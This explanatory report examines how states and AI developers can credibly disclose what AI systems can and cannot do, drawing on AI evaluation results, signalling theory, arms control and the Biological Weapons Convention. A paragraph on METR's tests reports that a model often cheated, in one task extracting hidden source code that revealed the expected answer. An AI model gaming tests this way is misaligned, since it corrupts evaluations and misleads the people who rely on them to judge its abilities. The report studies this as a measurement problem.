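# How states and AI developers can credibly disclose what their AI systems can and cannot do

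## What a capability claim is and why it is hard to check

An AI capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, what it cannot do, or how it compares with another system. Companies make such claims when they release a product, and governments either make them or deliberately say nothing about the systems they build for their own use. A regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale, or a government trying to learn whether a rival has pulled ahead, relies mostly on what the developer (the company or state body that trained the model) chooses to disclose. Arms control has involved a similar problem for decades, and AI policy borrows heavily from it.

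For example, on 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models got in on every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per break-in.

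A government that trusts neither Britain nor the United States would find this claim hard to check. Zero Energy belongs to AISI. The government can buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra, but not to the version AISI tested, which was a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off. If the government's analysts try the public model on a network they built and it fails, they will not know whether the model was too weak, the safeguards interfered or they prompted it badly. They may also wonder whether Britain gains something by making an ally's model look powerful.

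### Models, weights and tests

A model of this kind is a program that turns an input, usually text, into an output through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, the developer starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the outputs more closely match the training data or score better under a scoring rule. Nobody writes the weights by hand or decides what each one is for. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has a vast number of weights, and anyone who copies the file that stores them has the model.

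Not even an expert knows how to read the model's abilities off that file, the way an engineer can estimate a missile's range from its engine and fuel tank. A skill such as finding a flaw in a web server emerges when a great many weights, most of which also serve other tasks, act together on a particular input, so it has no single location in the file. Researchers who study the insides of models can identify some of the concepts there, but they are far from being able to list a model's abilities.

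People find out what a model can do by running capability tests, also called evaluations, which give the model a set of tasks under stated conditions and record how it does. The tester still has to infer the ability from the results. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what being capable at the task means, and they show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

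The conditions matter as much as the tasks, because what a system can do depends on the model and its setup together. A model on its own only produces output. To break into a network, it needs prompts, enough computing time and a harness (or scaffold), which is ordinary software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and controls how much of the history the model sees.

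ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, shows how much a score can depend on the setup around the model. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and had the record summarised instead of cut, the same model scored 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed.

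Elicitation is the usual term for getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by the evaluation group METR, which found that better elicitation improved performance on certain tasks much more than moving to a newer version of the model did.

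### Four kinds of claim

Developers and testers make four kinds of claims about models, and each kind needs its own evidence. A "can" claim is that a system can do some task, and a "cannot" claim is that it can't. A comparative claim is that one system is more or less capable than another. An identity claim is that the model in use is the one that was tested.

To claim that a model can do a task is to claim that it does the task in at least one set-up (some prompt, some tools, some budget), so a single success proves the claim. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's testing, GPT-6 Astra independently found two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Once somebody has confirmed one of these flaws, statistics aren't needed to show that the model can find one.

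A model's success on a task is evidence of capability only if it is genuine. METR (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a suite of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and about 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if it excluded those attempts. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

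A success also proves only that the model could do the task it actually did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) recounts that a configuration mistake in the Zero Energy test gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. AISI therefore observed a model that started from something like an existing foothold and beat a network's automated security controls, with no security team watching. That evidence settles the matter for AISI's staff, who observed the test, but a foreign government receives it only as a blog post and a technical report.

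No number of failures can prove a "cannot" claim, because the claim covers every set-up, including those nobody has tried. According to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have got in with more time, more computing or different prompts. The same limit applies when testers deliberately vary the conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied how scores change as the computing budget grows, and still presents its results as a conservative lower bound on what such scaling can achieve.

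Chance makes a capability claim harder to check even when the set-up stays fixed. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, it fails *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For twelve runs, this stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 22%, so a model that succeeds one time in five could still fail all twelve. Attackers can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds once in a hundred runs on average has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred runs, which would cost about $17,000 at $168 a run.

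Two results on GPT-6 Astra show how quickly a negative finding can become outdated. In September 2026, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and took this as evidence that the model can carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The two testers used different targets, so both could be right. But if someone had shortened Irregular's finding to "GPT-6 Astra cannot break into hardened systems", AISI's result would have contradicted it about three months later. OpenAI had been more cautious in August, before the model's release, when it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking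 ability. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

A claim that model A is more capable than model B is also a claim that B, at its best, cannot match A, so comparative claims are stronger than they look. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the model had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities "of any model in the world". Read literally, that includes models that other developers had built but not released, which Anthropic had no obvious way to test.

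Even the ranking of two public models can change with the harness settings. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, far above GPT-5.6 Sol under the official harness, but The Decoder reported that OpenAI's model moved ahead, at 38.3%, with its two changed settings. OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, so the two scores are from the same test only if the Opus score does too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that when two teams test different models, each using its own best scaffold, the quality of the scaffolds confounds the comparison. A common, minimal harness removes that problem but may suit one model better than the other. ARC Prize has decided to publish scores from both the common harness and developers' own harnesses, clearly labelled. A rival state probably has more reason to worry about the score with the developer's own harness, because the developer will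 not be using the minimal one.

Identity claims get the least attention, but failing to verify them can invalidate the other three kinds of claim. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone may use, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding versions also describes two configurations of one model. A test of Fable could therefore correctly find that the system does not help with an attack, while a test of Mythos correctly finds that it does. An outsider who sends questions to a company's servers cannot see which weights produce the answers. The policy researcher Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* lists deceptions worth paying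 whistleblowers to expose, including a developer picking a convenient model to show its auditors.

### Missiles, software and dual use

Arms control developed around physical objects. Missiles take up room, come out of factories and need launchers, so an inspector can count them, and can watch one being cut up and know that there is one fewer. The weights of a frontier model fit on storage that a person can carry, and an inspector who watches a developer delete one copy learns nothing about any others. The model's abilities can also change between inspections if the developer removes its safeguards, trains it further on specialist material or, as with the puzzle games, switches on two settings.

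Training a frontier model still takes physical inputs that can be tracked, such as large numbers of specialised chips, and Brundage counts these among his reasons for thinking the problem is tractable. These inputs are evidence of what a developer could have trained, but they do not show what the resulting model can do or what its owner wants it for.

That last uncertainty comes from dual use, the term for technology that serves both civilian and military, or both harmless and harmful, ends. The search for software vulnerabilities is one of the clearest examples. Defenders who want to repair a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it do the same work to find it, so a model that is good at finding flaws can help both. Anthropic has given Mythos models to defenders to secure critical software, and at the launch of Fable 5 it warned that the same abilities, without safeguards, "could be misused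 to cause serious damage". A developer can therefore truthfully say that it built a system for defence without revealing what the system could do in an attack.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) analyzes this problem in terms of "distinguishability", the ease with which other states can tell civilian from military uses of a technology. Hickey builds on the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who add a second property, integration, or how deeply a technology is embedded in both sectors. When distinguishability is low, an inspector needs to see a lot before drawing a conclusion, and if the technology is also highly integrated, seeing that much will reveal military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect such technologies to be the hardest to monitor. Hickey classes general-purpose AI models as highly integrated. Their distinguishability tends to be low, because switching a model from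 customer support to intelligence analysis takes so little effort, but it varies across stages of development.

### Who wants to know

A rival state wants to know whether it faces a threat and whether it is falling behind. Regulators want to know whether a model is dangerous enough to need restrictions, customers whether it will do the job they are paying for, and the public, more loosely, whether the people in charge are telling the truth. A developer has reasons to give these audiences different answers. It gains from looking strong to customers, which is presumably why OpenAI explained a poor score on puzzle games. But it has a reason to understate dangerous abilities to regulators. Under OpenAI's own rules, for example, a Critical rating requires additional safeguards before release, which mean delay and expense. OpenAI gave its models that rating anyway, which is some evidence of candour,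 but weaker evidence than it might seem, since a reputation for dangerous power also attracts customers. On its launch page for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic warns of serious damage and boasts about the strongest model in the world within a few lines.

States face the same incentives, with higher stakes. A military may want its AI to look harmless so as not to provoke its neighbours, or, as Brundage notes, may want it to look more threatening to deter them. It cannot easily do both, because a statement meant for one audience reaches them all. Listeners know this, so how much they believe a claim depends on what the speaker would have gained by making it falsely. An honest developer may want to overcome this doubt with evidence, but Brundage also notes that the information that would convince outsiders may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

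### The Biological Weapons Convention as a comparison

The longest record of declarations that nobody can check comes from biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful or defensive justification. Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that whether an activity is permitted depends on its purpose, since the materials that go into a weapon also go into vaccines and medicines. The Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can call for consultations under Article V or take a complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and in 1986 the members agreed to exchange declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, known as confidence-building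 measures. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, nevertheless ran a massive offensive programme from the Convention's early days until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted it. AI models, like biological agents, are small, easy to hide, and harmless or dangerous depending on their use, and outsiders rely on what the owner declares. But the Convention binds states, whereas companies build most frontier models, and no treaty bans those models as the Convention bans biological weapons. Convention members also have to demonstrate only an absence, whereas an AI developer may want to prove a strength to one audience and a weakness to another, sometimes about the same model.

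## When a statement about hidden strength is believed

Economists and political scientists have worked out in some detail when a listener should believe a speaker who knows more and has different goals. They developed most of this theory for job applicants, company accounts and missiles, but it applies equally to a developer that knows more about its model's capabilities than a regulator, an investor or a rival state does.

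### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information if speaker and listener want nearly the same thing. Suppose a model's strength lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants an accurate estimate, while the developer wants the estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. The developer can't credibly give an exact figure, because the listener knows that if figures were taken at face value, the developer would add 0.1 to each.

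A vaguer statement can still be believed. If the developer can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", a listener who believes it will estimate 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer at 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, and both estimates miss that by 0.25, so it has no preference. Every weaker developer prefers the first message and every stronger one prefers the second, so nobody gains by lying. With a bias of 0.1, at most two messages can be credible. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing from what the developer says.

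Developers often want investors to think their model is strong and regulators to think it is harmless, whatever the truth. Every developer facing the same audience then makes the same claim, so the audience learns nothing from it.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that an otherwise empty statement can become informative when a second audience hears it. Suppose that a reputation for strength is worth 10 to a developer with a strong model, because investors keep paying once they see it work, but only 4 to a developer with a weak model, because investors soon find out. The regulator imposes restrictions that cost 6 on any developer it thinks has a strong model. If they could speak to each audience privately, both developers would tell investors "strong" and the regulator "weak", so neither audience would learn anything. If they must speak publicly, the strong developer gains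 4 by saying "strong" while the weak one would lose 2, so both audiences can believe the claim. But if the restrictions cost only 3, both developers would claim to be strong. A company's public warning about its own model therefore proves little when the publicity is worth more than the restrictions cost.

A second audience can also keep an otherwise honest speaker from telling the truth. For example, a developer might admit a weakness to a regulator in confidence but deny it when investors are listening.

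### Evidence and silence

The outcome is different if the developer can show evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that when evidence is free, checkable and known to exist, almost everyone ends up disclosing it. On the same scale from 0 to 1, if developers wanted to look strong but all stayed silent, the listener would assume the average, 0.5. Developers above 0.5 would then do better by showing their evidence. Those still silent would average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would show theirs too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with the listener reading silence as the worst case.

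Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this stops working if the listener is unsure whether the evidence exists. A silent developer may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. Let *q* be the probability that the developer holds evidence and *t* the cutoff below which it keeps quiet. The silent developers are then a mixture. Some have no evidence (probability 1 − *q*, average strength 0.5), and others are hiding a result below *t* (probability *qt*, average strength *t*/2). A developer exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so *t* must equal the average of the whole silent group:

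*t* = [(1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *qt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

The solution is *t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)). If there is a 50% chance that the developer holds evidence, developers who hold it stay silent if they fall below about 0.41. The cutoff falls to about 0.24 at 90% and about 0.09 at 99%. The share of silent developers who are hiding something also rises, from about 29% when the chance is 50% to about 68% when it is 90%.

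A rule requiring every developer to run a particular test would therefore do some good even if they could keep the results private, because they could no longer excuse their silence by saying they hadn't run it.

Unravelling works much better for claims that a model can do something than for claims that it can't. A developer that says its model can find software flaws could show a flaw the model found, so a listener may reasonably doubt the claim if the developer never does. But a developer can't give checkable proof that its model is unable to do something, so a regulator can't treat missing proof as an admission that the model can do it. The most the regulator can ask for is the result of a good test, which is weaker evidence.

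Disclosure may also harm the discloser, because the evidence reveals secrets. If this loss is *c* on the same scale, the cutoff for disclosing is 2*c*. With a loss of 0.2, everyone below 0.4 stays quiet, even when the listener knows that the evidence exists.

### How far a clean result should move a sceptic

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose half of 200 developers are concealing a dangerous ability, so an outsider starts with a 50% suspicion of any one of them. Each developer publishes a report about its own model. All 100 honest developers can issue a clean report, but so can 90 of the 100 liars. Since 90 of the 190 clean reports come from liars, a clean report lowers the suspicion only from 50% to 47%.

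Now replace the report with a test that catches 80% of the liars and never flags an honest developer. Twenty liars get through alongside the 100 honest developers, and the suspicion after a clean result is 20 in 120, or 17%. The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds of lying after a clean result = odds before × (share of liars who get a clean result / share of honest developers who do)

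The credibility of the evidence depends on how much harder it would be for a liar to produce than for an honest speaker. A longer or more detailed report doesn't help the listener if a liar could have written it just as easily.

A hostile government whose suspicion starts at 90% will still be at 64% after the same clean test, so evidence that satisfies a domestic regulator may reasonably leave a rival unconvinced. Repeating the test helps only if a liar who passed once could fail the next time. Two independent tests of this quality would bring a 50% suspicion below 4%, but if the trick that defeats the first also defeats the second, the suspicion stays at 17%. Somebody also has to establish that the test catches 80% of liars, which is difficult because nobody knows about the ones who pass.

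### Signals that a liar cannot afford

A speaker without checkable evidence can still do something expensive. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market is the standard example. Employers can't see ability directly, but a degree can convince them even if it teaches nothing, provided that able people find it easier to get. A signal separates honest speakers from liars when

cost to an honest speaker < value of being believed < cost to a liar.

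Suppose a speaker gains 10 by being believed. A signal works if an honest speaker loses 6 by sending it and a liar loses 14, because only the honest speaker gains overall. If everyone loses 6, liars will send it too, so a signal can require a large sacrifice and still not prove that the speaker is honest.

James Fearon applied the idea to foreign policy in the 1990s and separated two ways of paying. A leader can tie his hands, by making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon, or sink costs, by spending money at once on something like mobilising troops. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, extends this to four types in *Decoding Intentions* and gives examples from AI:

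- **Tied hands:** the sender makes a public commitment and pays if it breaks it. A developer might promise to test and evaluate its models.
- **Sunk costs:** the price is part of the commitment from the start, as with licensing requirements or large investments in testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** the sender goes on paying in the future, for example through sustained verification of its AI systems or accounting for the chips in its data centres.
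- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays up front but can recover the money over time, depending on what it does. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow.

As the title suggests, these signals mainly indicate what somebody intends to do, and they don't transfer easily to claims about what a model can do. A testing centre costs a developer the same whether or not its model can help design a pathogen. Paying for one shows that the developer has money and perhaps that it takes safety seriously, but it doesn't meet Spence's condition as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

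Tied hands work better, but only where a lie is likely to come out. If a false claim gains a developer 10 and exposure would lose it 50, the threat deters lying only when the chance of exposure is above 20%. Instalment costs seem the most useful of the four for this purpose, because a developer that submits to continuing checks raises that chance with each check. But the deterrence then comes mostly from the checks rather than from the cost of submitting to them.

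Spending can be more informative for claims of strength, since some investments pay off only if the model works. Withholding a finished model may also be informative, because the developer gives up revenue. In both cases, the listener has to recognise the cost. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials can misread a signal when they lack context.

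### Why states refuse to be transparent

States often refuse inspections that could prove their claims. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the security risk, since inspectors who can see whether a state is keeping an agreement can usually see other things as well, including how to attack it. Outsiders tend to suspect instead that the state has something to hide.

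Their model has one state that may secretly arm and another that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, *k* the cost of trying, and *G* what the cheater would gain from success, compared with being caught and punished. Let τ be the chance that the monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *S* the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

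[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. With illustrative values of λ = 0.2, *G* = 10, *k* = 0.5 and *S* = 3, the monitors need to catch at least 37.5% of attempts. If success is worth 15 instead of 10, they need to catch about 79%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum level of openness, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information, by attacking or arming itself, than keep the agreement. Suppose this happens once monitoring catches 60% of attempts. An agreement is then possible in the first case, where catching 37.5% is enough. It is impossible in the second, even though both states would want one, because no level of inspection would suit them both.

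Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in British policy between the world wars. Naval treaties limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and feared that France would stop relying on the guarantee if it learned of the shortages. Britain therefore had to worry about what inspections would reveal to an ally as well as to its rivals, much as a developer has to worry about both investors and regulators.

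When the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, it first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed intrusive inspections but protected key military installations. At one missile factory, the American plan relied on a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

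Coe and Vaynman suggest that the trade-off eases when a trusted third party does the inspecting and reports only on compliance, when there are better ways to watch from outside, or when societies are already open. But intelligence agencies can infiltrate the third party, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that this partly explains why Iraq failed to prove that it had disarmed.

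Their most surprising result is that without the trade-off, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could increase openness until detection was certain. That last step is doubtful for AI, because even unlimited access to a model does not make a tester certain that it lacks an ability. An agreement about what models cannot do might therefore fail even between states with no military secrets to protect. The result applies more easily to agreements about activities that inspectors can in principle observe, such as how many chips a state uses for training. The trade-off is severe for AI in at least one respect, because an inspector who can copy a model's weights can take the model itself, while one who has toured a missile factory still has to build the missile.

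Proving that a capability exists can sometimes destroy it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an adversary learns of them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability. A state can't deter anyone with a capability it keeps secret. If it merely claims to have one, it probably won't be believed, and if it demonstrates the capability, it may lose it.

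Green and Long advise governments to consider how replaceable the capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), they later concluded that states behave in much the same way, and are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary may struggle to respond. A state can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviets had developed a countermeasure.

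An AI system that finds software flaws fits this pattern fairly well. A single unknown flaw is a clear example of a clandestine capability, since the software's maker can repair it once it is revealed. Revealing the flaw does much less to reduce the value of the model that found it, because the model can look for another. A state could therefore prove a "can" claim by revealing one flaw, as long as the flaw did not disclose too much about the method. It would be more reluctant if the model could find only a few flaws, or if the demonstration might prompt its rival to search the rival's own systems with a similar model.

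### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), use two properties, distinguishability and integration, which Hickey later applied to AI. They judge distinguishability by whether military and civilian versions look different, are made by different routes, and are deployed in different ways, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration depends on how many uses the technology has across the armed forces and the economy, and on how cheaply people can adopt it.

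Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, which gave 29 cases. Their results fall into four groups:

| | Civilian and military uses easy to tell apart | Civilian and military uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
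| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements checked by intelligence services or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006: no agreements |

The bottom-right corner is called the "dead zone". Of the five technologies there, only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and American intelligence could tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached agreement. Peaceful and hostile spacecraft, however,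 became harder to tell apart as they gained the ability to approach and dock with one another, because a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone, which fits Hickey's reading of general-purpose models. But they are extrapolating, because their data set covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It excludes technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is largely what they expect AI to do.

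The answer also depends on the stage of development. Hickey finds it hard to separate civilian from military purposes in a model's inputs, though he considers computing power the most promising place to try. At deployment, converting a model to military use takes steps that may be visible, such as combining it with military hardware and testing it for compatibility with defence systems. For nuclear weapons, Coe and Vaynman write that producing fissile material takes a few large plants and a lot of time, while turning it into a weapon is a small job that many military bases could hide. Training a frontier model resembles producing the material, and adapting a finished model resembles building the weapon. If AI has a way out of the dead zone, it is probably through large-scale training, although inspecting data centres that also serve other customers would expose those customers' secrets.

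A state can show that its model can break into a hardened network without proving what the model is for. Distinguishability matters more when the state wants to show that its model is not a weapon, or that it has no other model that is. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capability, because others can observe an attack more easily than an ability. They acknowledge that this means nobody can respond until the damage is done.

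### Whether it is safer to know

Everything so far assumes that a rival's true strength is worth knowing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) tests that assumption in a mathematical model and finds that it holds only in some kinds of race.

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability *x*, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, and with probability 1 − *s* this causes a disaster that hits both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is the enmity between them.

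The chance of winning depends on the lead in performance and on a number *m*, the race's decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

A state gains more by cutting corners as *m* rises and the race becomes more decisive. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6, and 88% when *m* is 20.

Public knowledge of capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far apart the states are. States that find they are far apart take fewer risks, because the weaker one can't catch up by taking them and the stronger one doesn't need to. If they find they are close, they cut safety drastically. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 or more makes the race perfectly safe, while a gap of 0.09 gives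 a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster.

When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states, which assume they are behind, take risks and sometimes win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulated example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. States that do not know even their own capability are never worse off than under private knowledge, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

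The historical examples in the paper illustrate both effects, though they are too few and too selective to test the model. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would accept that it was behind and give way. Instead, the Americans built faster. By 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race, but the Soviets would have had to disclose weakness, which Khrushchev did not want to do. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviets were far ahead, so the Americans took his unverified boast seriously, although under the simplest theory they should have ignored it. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, was a real demonstration between close competitors, and it too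 made the United States speed up.

Applying the result to AI means guessing at *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with novel fields, where luck matters a lot, and high decisiveness with technologies that improve on existing ones. Frontier models look more like the improving technologies, since each builds on the last, and the leading developers are often close in capability. The model predicts that openness about capabilities makes a race more dangerous under these conditions. But it compares only full knowledge with none and takes the information as given, so it doesn't cover states that choose what to reveal, reveal only part of it, or lie. In addition, "capability" in the model means a state's capacity to do research, which a test score for one finished AI system measures only indirectly.

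## Voluntary declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The confidence-building measures (CBMs) are forms that members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to send to the United Nations every year. A review conference created them in September 1986 to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to encourage peaceful cooperation in biology. Experts from 39 states worked out the details the following spring, and the first forms were due by 15 October 1987.

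### The forms

The 1986 conference agreed on four measures. In 1991 the members expanded the list to seven, and in 2011 they dropped one and made small changes to the rest. The Implementation Support Unit, the UN office in Geneva that runs the system, describes them in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022):

| Form | What a state describes | Agreed |
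|---|---|---|
| **A, part 1** | Laboratories that meet very high safety standards for dangerous organisms, or that specialise in work directly related to the Convention | 1986 |
| **A, part 2** | National programmes of research on defence against biological weapons | 1991 |
| **B** | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| **C** | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
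| **D** | How it promotes contacts between scientists | 1986, dropped in 2011 |
| **E** | Relevant laws and regulations | 1991 |
| **F** | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| **G** | Factories that make vaccines | 1991 |

A cover sheet lets a state tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. Most of the forms cover places and programmes. They give much less information about purpose, which determines whether the work is legal.

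Each state is supposed to name an official as its contact point, who collects the information from ministries, military laboratories, universities and companies. The support unit surveyed contact points at a workshop in late 2024. Its chief, Daniel Feakes, presented the results at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Of the roughly 60 people who replied, 42% had done the work for only one or two years, and about half said they needed guidance or significant help. Feakes added that many countries give the contact point no legal authority to demand information from anyone else in government.

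The finished return goes to the support unit, which posts it on a website. Every member state can read every return, but the public can read one only if the state that filed it agrees. Returns cover the previous calendar year and are due on 15 April. A state that misses the date faces no penalty, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, advises in *How to submit* (2024) that a late return is much better than none.

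### Who files and who reads

Only 17 states filed returns in 1987. The number reached 52 in 1996, then fell to 35 in 2003, two years after negotiations on a legally binding verification protocol collapsed. It rose to 71 in 2010 and 92 in 2021, the first time half the members had taken part. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024. The convention now has 189 member states. By mid-August 2025, Feakes had received 102 returns, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier.

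Much of the recent growth comes from training. The support unit has run 55 training activities since 2022, and the number of states that have never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Donations from a few governments pay for most of the training, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse if the money stopped.

States differ widely in how often they file, which the totals don't show. Up to 2021, North Korea had filed once, in 1990, and Iran had filed 11 times in 35 years. But a missing return is weak evidence of a violation, because so many states with little biology to hide don't file either. As in Dye's model, a state may not have filed only because nobody gathered the information.

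Most returns are still not public. In *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, excluding duplicates, of which 31 were public. In 2025, 35% of returns were public, or roughly 36, so fewer than one in five members made a return public that year. Iris Hunger and Nicolas Isla argued for more openness as early as 2006 in *Confidence-building needs transparency*.

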